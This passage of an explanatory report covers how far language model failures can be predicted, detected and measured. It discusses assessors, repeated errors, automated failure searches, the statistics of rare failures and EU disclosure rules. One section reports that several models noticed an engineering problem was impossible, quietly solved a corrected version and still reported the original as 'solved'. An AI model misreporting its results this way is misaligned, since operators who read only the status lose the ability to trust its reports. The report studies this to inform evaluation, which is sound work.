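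The researchers paired each of 41 models with each of 12 simple assessors, for 492 pairs. Each assessor turned the question into numbers in one of four ways and used one of three standard classifiers. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and tested them on another part.

Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of tasks at a 20% error tolerance. That tolerance isn't very demanding, because the most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, already answered 75% of questions correctly. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for all pairs below 5%. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the assessors were deliberately basic, so these figures are a baseline to improve on.

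A model can also score well by being accurate, even if its assessor cannot predict which tasks it will fail. If the model is right on 85% of tasks and the error limit is 20%, every task can be accepted even when the assessor gives them all the same forecast.

The assessor's worst mistakes were to underestimate GPT-4o's chance of success on some very long questions, many about law or engineering, and to overestimate it on some short questions, many of which looked straightforward.

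### Errors that a model repeats every time

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The study used 265,000 answers collected by 53 people for a university course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, and its consistency was a better guide to which answers were right.

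GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check of Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence. Part of the agreement between attempts came from a bias toward options in certain positions. An operator can detect this bias by shuffling the options between attempts, but not by repeating the question unchanged.

More samples don't help when a model has a stable preference for a wrong answer. Suppose it picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 60% of the time. With enough samples, the majority answer will almost certainly be wrong, and about 60% of the samples will agree on it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong majority answers such preferences could explain. Their estimates were 81 to 93% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 59 to 78% on competition mathematics,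 and nearly all of it for five open models. Agreement still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, so it is some evidence that an answer is right.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of error detector on these repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's first answer. The table shows the range of AUROC across four open models and two sets of short factual questions, one on science and one on trivia.

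| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst for detecting repeated ones. A repeated error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, so the method rates it as reliable as the model's most reliable answers and more reliable than correct answers whose samples vary. The probes in this study read the model's activations after the answer. Their performance dropped less on repeated errors because they don't depend on variation across samples.

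Repeated errors may become a larger share of all errors as models improve. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Suppose a model makes ten varying errors and five repeated ones per 100 questions, and its successor makes two varying errors and five repeated ones. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. If semantic entropy scores 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones, its overall AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.58, even though the new model makes less than half as many errors. Long tasks may be different, because Hägele and colleagues found that failures become more random the longer a model reasons or acts.

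A second model helps predict failure if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations too. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the finding of Kim and colleagues that, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same option about 60% of the time. Because more accurate models share more errors, a second model may help less with today's leading models than it did in Tan and colleagues' study.

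The second model's activations aren't always necessary. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared only the text of answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model answered consistently across samples, other models disagreed with it more often if it was wrong. On a range of long-form tasks, combining this disagreement with the variation among each model's samples improved the choice of which answers to withhold.

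### Tasks unlike the training examples

Probes and assessors learn from past cases, so they may fail on new kinds of task. If an assessor is trained only on records of typed letters, its training data won't show that the model can't read handwriting. The assessor will predict success on a handwritten letter that resembles the typed ones in length and vocabulary, and the clerk will be less likely to check the model's work.

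Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their assessors only on MMLU-Pro, then tested them on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The pairs of model and assessor could accept fewer tasks than on MMLU-Pro, and their calibration in particular got worse. The best pairs on BIG-Bench-Hard were also different from the best on MMLU-Pro, so an operator who chose an assessor by its MMLU-Pro results could have picked one that worked poorly on other tasks.

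In Tan and colleagues' study, probes trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 when the subject stayed the same. With the second model's activations, the range on the new subject was 0.79 to 0.88. The change of subject was mild, since both sets consist of short factual questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

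These results cover small or older models, so they don't show how well an assessor would predict a leading 2026 model's failures on an unfamiliar task. Assessors that used demand ratings lost less accuracy on new benchmarks than those that used word vectors, which suggests that the choice of features matters. Until an operator has checked an assessor's forecasts on a new kind of document, she has little reason to use it to choose which of those documents to leave unchecked.

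### Warnings that do not reach the operator

A model can notice that something is wrong and still give the operator the wrong signal. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because the researchers had changed a value or an assumption. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end moving down 2.84 mm.

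Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt suggested that a problem might be flawed. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to do so in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies described the flaw, but 11 of them then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

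An engineer who read one of those replies would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would pass the numbers on. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer. Other failures contained no correct warning because the older Sonnet 5 made the relevant check, on 14 of the 30 impossible problems, but drew the wrong conclusion.

Yang and Wang later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

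| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

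The new format made three models reject far more impossible problems, but three models also solved fewer valid ones. Asking for a defect may have prompted the models to check more carefully and also to report what they found. Most misses in which a model had stated the flaw came from the beam problem, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a natural response. AI raters judged whether a reply had stated the flaw, and no human experts checked their judgments.

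Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs. About a day later, with the same prompt, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether the model's results vary that much between runs. An operator who had decided to trust its "solved" status after the first three runs would have had no warning of the change unless she kept testing it with impossible problems.

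## Finding unlisted failures and the limits of testing

An operator can keep testing a model with impossible problems because Yang and Wang had already found that weakness. Evaluators look for weaknesses that no benchmark lists by grouping a model's known errors, generating new questions and collecting reports from users. Evaluators find many failures this way, but these searches don't measure how often a model fails. When failures are rare, measuring how often they occur takes a very large number of tests.

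### From grouped errors to generated questions

Researchers first automated the search for weak spots in image classifiers. They called it slice discovery. A slice is a set of cases that have something in common and that the classifier often gets wrong. Domino, a method from 2022, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. It then looks for groups of similar images with similar errors. Because its lists can represent text as well as images, Domino can also suggest a phrase that describes each group. With a method like this, a hospital could discover that its model tends to fail on handwritten letters, even if nobody had labelled the letters as typed or handwritten. Weakness trees such as EvalTree's apply a similar idea to benchmark questions.

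Grouping errors can't reveal failures on cases missing from the test set. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write new tests. GPT-4 proposed topics within a broad subject such as history, then wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that the tested models weren't given. The articles made GPT-4's own answers more reliable and let it ask questions too hard for it to answer from memory. GPT-4 also received a tested model's accuracy on each earlier topic and used these scores to propose harder topics.

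The new tests produced 22% more errors than existing benchmarks. Gemini Pro was one of the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, so nobody could have predicted from its score that it would do worse than some much smaller models on the Permian extinction and on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

Later methods also train the model that writes the questions. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner trained by reinforcement learning found 126 failures in models that interpret images, while the best alternative found 109. It also tested 11 skills that no other method had tested. It reached some of these only late in training, after exploiting the models' basic weaknesses, so a shorter search would have missed them.

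### A search step by step

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the search between exploring new topics and examining known failures more closely. The program starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. In each round, it generates either a question on a topic unlike those it has covered or a variation on an earlier question, for example with different names or quantities.

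To choose which earlier question to build on, the program gives each candidate the score

p̂ + β√(ln N / n),

where p̂ is the share of its n variations that the model failed, N is the number of attempts at the level above, and β sets how much the program favours neglected questions. Suppose β is 1 and N is 12. A question with six failures in ten variations scores 1.10, while one with one failure in two scores 1.61. The program picks the second, because two attempts are too few to judge it.

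A language model with access to web search and Python then writes the new question and a reference answer. The tested model answers, a judge model compares the two answers, and the program updates its counts. After 100 rounds for each of five benchmarks, the program groups the failures by comparing both the questions and descriptions of the errors, since the tested model can fail two chemistry questions for unrelated reasons. A language model then describes each group after seeing typical failures, failures at the edge of the group, and similar questions that the tested model got right. Without these correctly answered questions, it might describe the weakness too broadly.

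For DeepSeek-V3.2, the search found 10 groups of failures, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, they cost less than $0.10 each on average, or under $50 for all 500. But about a third to a half of the failures fitted no group, so the group descriptions would not help a user foresee them.

Newer OpenAI models had fewer groups of failures. GPT-3.5 had 16 and GPT-5.2 had 5, including one on hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy. Part of this decline occurs simply because a model that fails less often has fewer failures to group. But if the remaining weaknesses are as narrow as hyperfine splitting, a user who knows only a model's accuracy in chemistry or physics is unlikely to anticipate them.

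### Why a search does not give a failure rate

GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama-3.3-70B did. It did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on Claude's questions and 10 percentage points better on Llama's. These rates depend on the question writer as well as the tested model. Some of the failures may be the question writer's mistakes. Human raters judged about 94% of sampled reference answers correct, and a weaker writer may make more mistakes.

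*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes a model's failure rate, which is an average over the questions it receives, from the set of questions it fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7% of school mathematics problems drawn at random. It failed 28 to 30% of the problems that the researchers' program selected from the same pool as predicted failures. The first figure estimates how often the model fails on that pool, and the second measures how well the program finds failures.

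A tester can estimate the failure rate in real use from a guided sample if she knows how common each kind of case is. Suppose 10% of a hospital's letters are handwritten, but she makes them half of her sample, and the model fails on 40% of handwritten letters and 1% of typed ones. The failure rate in the sample is 20.5%, but weighting the two groups by their true frequency gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. Testers usually can't weight generated questions this way, because nobody knows how often real users would ask about a topic such as hyperfine splitting.

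Searches also miss a model's failures when the question writer makes the same mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote them, had answered 8 incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on 5 of those 8, so an automatic comparison of the two models' answers would have marked Flash's answer correct.

### Reports from real use

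Users encounter failures that no tester thought of, such as the advice to walk to a car wash. But the number of complaints doesn't show how often a model fails, because ten complaints could come from a thousand uses or a million. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, and call for registries that also record exposure, such as the number of tasks or hours of use. Even then, a registry would include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported.

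Exposure data, such as miles driven, can change how systems compare on failures. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report miles driven and disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by disengagements per mile than by total disengagements.

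Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the apparent fall in Waymo's rate, about 2% a month, from no change. Language model failures may cluster in the same way, since a faulty update or an unusual batch of documents can cause many at once.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

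To measure a failure rate, a tester draws cases at random from those the system will handle. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A model that passes all of 300 tests could still be wrong on 1% of cases.

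| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests for one domain | Clean tests for 200 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 6,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 6 million |

If a person checks each answer for $5, the 600,000 tests for an error rate below 0.1% cost $3 million. Even that many tests can't give 95% confidence about all 200 domains together. If the true error rate were 0.1% everywhere, each domain would have a 5% chance of passing, so about ten would pass by luck. Being 95% sure that no such domain passes takes about 8,300 tests per domain, or 1.7 million in total.

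Good models also often fail this test. A model with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A tester can allow one failure, but then needs about 4,700 tests to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and the marking is perfect. If the 3,000 questions are 30 variations of each of 100 originals, and results for variations of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the questions are equivalent to only about 194 independent tests. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If instead all 3,000 tests are independent but the marker misses 40% of errors, the bound is about 0.17%.

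### What pooling saves and assumes

Testers could run far fewer tests by combining the domains. If a model passed 15 tests in each of 200 domains, or 3,000 in all, the result would show that its average error rate across domains is below 0.1%. To apply that figure to each domain, testers would have to assume that the domains have similar error rates. Passing the 15 tests in a single domain rules out only error rates above about 18%. A model that was wrong 10% of the time in one domain and never in the others would have a 21% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

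Partial pooling estimates each domain's error rate by combining its own results with the typical rate in other domains. Suppose results from other domains suggest an error rate of about 1%, and the testers give that rate as much weight as 100 tests. If the model then fails 5 of 50 tests on handwritten letters, the estimate is (1 + 5)/(100 + 50), or 4%, although the observed rate is 10%. Partial pooling works well when domains differ only moderately, but it can hide the exceptional weakness that an operator most needs to find.

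*ProEval* uses results from other models instead of other domains. It estimates which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, tests the new model on the most informative ones, and predicts its results on the rest. When other models' results on the same benchmark were available, its estimate was often within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true error rate after one or two questions. The method assumes that the new model fails in much the same pattern as earlier ones. Using results from dissimilar models increased the estimation error by up to 100 times, so the program looks for models with similar results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three.

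An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is useful for comparing versions during development, but it can't show that an error rate is below 0.1%. Results from earlier models are also least informative about a weakness that none of those models had.

### The classic argument about very low failure rates

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that some safety-critical software is supposed to meet. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software or 342 years for a thousand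 copies running in parallel.

Assuming beforehand that all failure rates are equally likely doesn't help an engineer much. If the software then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To claim more, she needs strong evidence from another source, and she has to justify that evidence too.

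Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. For example, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and engineers can measure how often only by observing these rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli concluded that this approach also requires an impractical amount of testing.

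Later work didn't overturn this conclusion. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software is in operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

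The argument is less restrictive for language models in one respect, because many of their tasks take seconds and a developer can run thousands at once. If a program can mark the answers, it is feasible to run the 3 million tests needed for an error rate of one in a million. It is harder to get correct answers for realistic work and to make the test cases resemble what users will ask. Most office work doesn't require a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but for an agent that controls medical equipment, developers would need other protection, such as a separate device that limits what the agent can do.

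### Why results expire

A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model miscopies 0.1% of typed letters and 10% of handwritten ones. If 1% of a hospital's letters are handwritten, its overall error rate is about 0.2%. If the hospital then takes over a clinic and the handwritten share rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 2.1%. A hospital with separate figures for the two kinds of letter can calculate the new rate without more tests, while one with only the overall figure has to test again. Neither has any evidence about kinds of letter that only the clinic receives.

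Changes to the prompt, the tools or the documents a system uses can also invalidate earlier results. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No component seems to have failed on its own, so separate tests of the model and the search tool could miss the problem.

When a developer replaces the model, repeating all the tests could mean checking another 600,000 answers. If testers have already checked the old model's answers to the same tasks, they need to check only the answers that changed, which would be 6,000 if 1% changed. This doesn't reduce the work for long reports, because almost every answer will be worded differently.

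Benchmarks also lose value when their questions and answers get into training data. Suppose a model would get 10% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions wrong if it had never seen them. If it has memorized the answers to 300 of them, its measured error rate will be about 7%. If those 300 questions all concern law, the model will look more reliable in law than it is. Keeping questions private or writing new ones reduces this risk.

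Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained models on failures that their search had found, mixed with questions the models had answered correctly. The models improved on error-prone questions without getting worse on ordinary benchmarks. As with clock reading, though, progress on known failures is only weak evidence of progress on unknown ones.

### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to tell their customers about such limits. Article 13 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and essential services. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy that the developer has tested and that users can expect, and how the developer measured it. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, which for the hospital's model would include handwriting.

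Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy or number of tests. A developer could therefore report 99% accuracy from 100 tests or from 100,000, although that result from only 100 tests is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances also can't cover a weakness that nobody could have foreseen.

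Most general-purpose chatbots aren't high-risk systems in themselves. Their developers usually publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. These typically give benchmark scores in subjects such as science, programming and medicine, but the scores are only a rough guide to reliability in each subject. Even a perfect score on a 200-question medical test would be consistent with an error rate of 1.5% on similar questions, and the rate could be higher on other kinds of questions.
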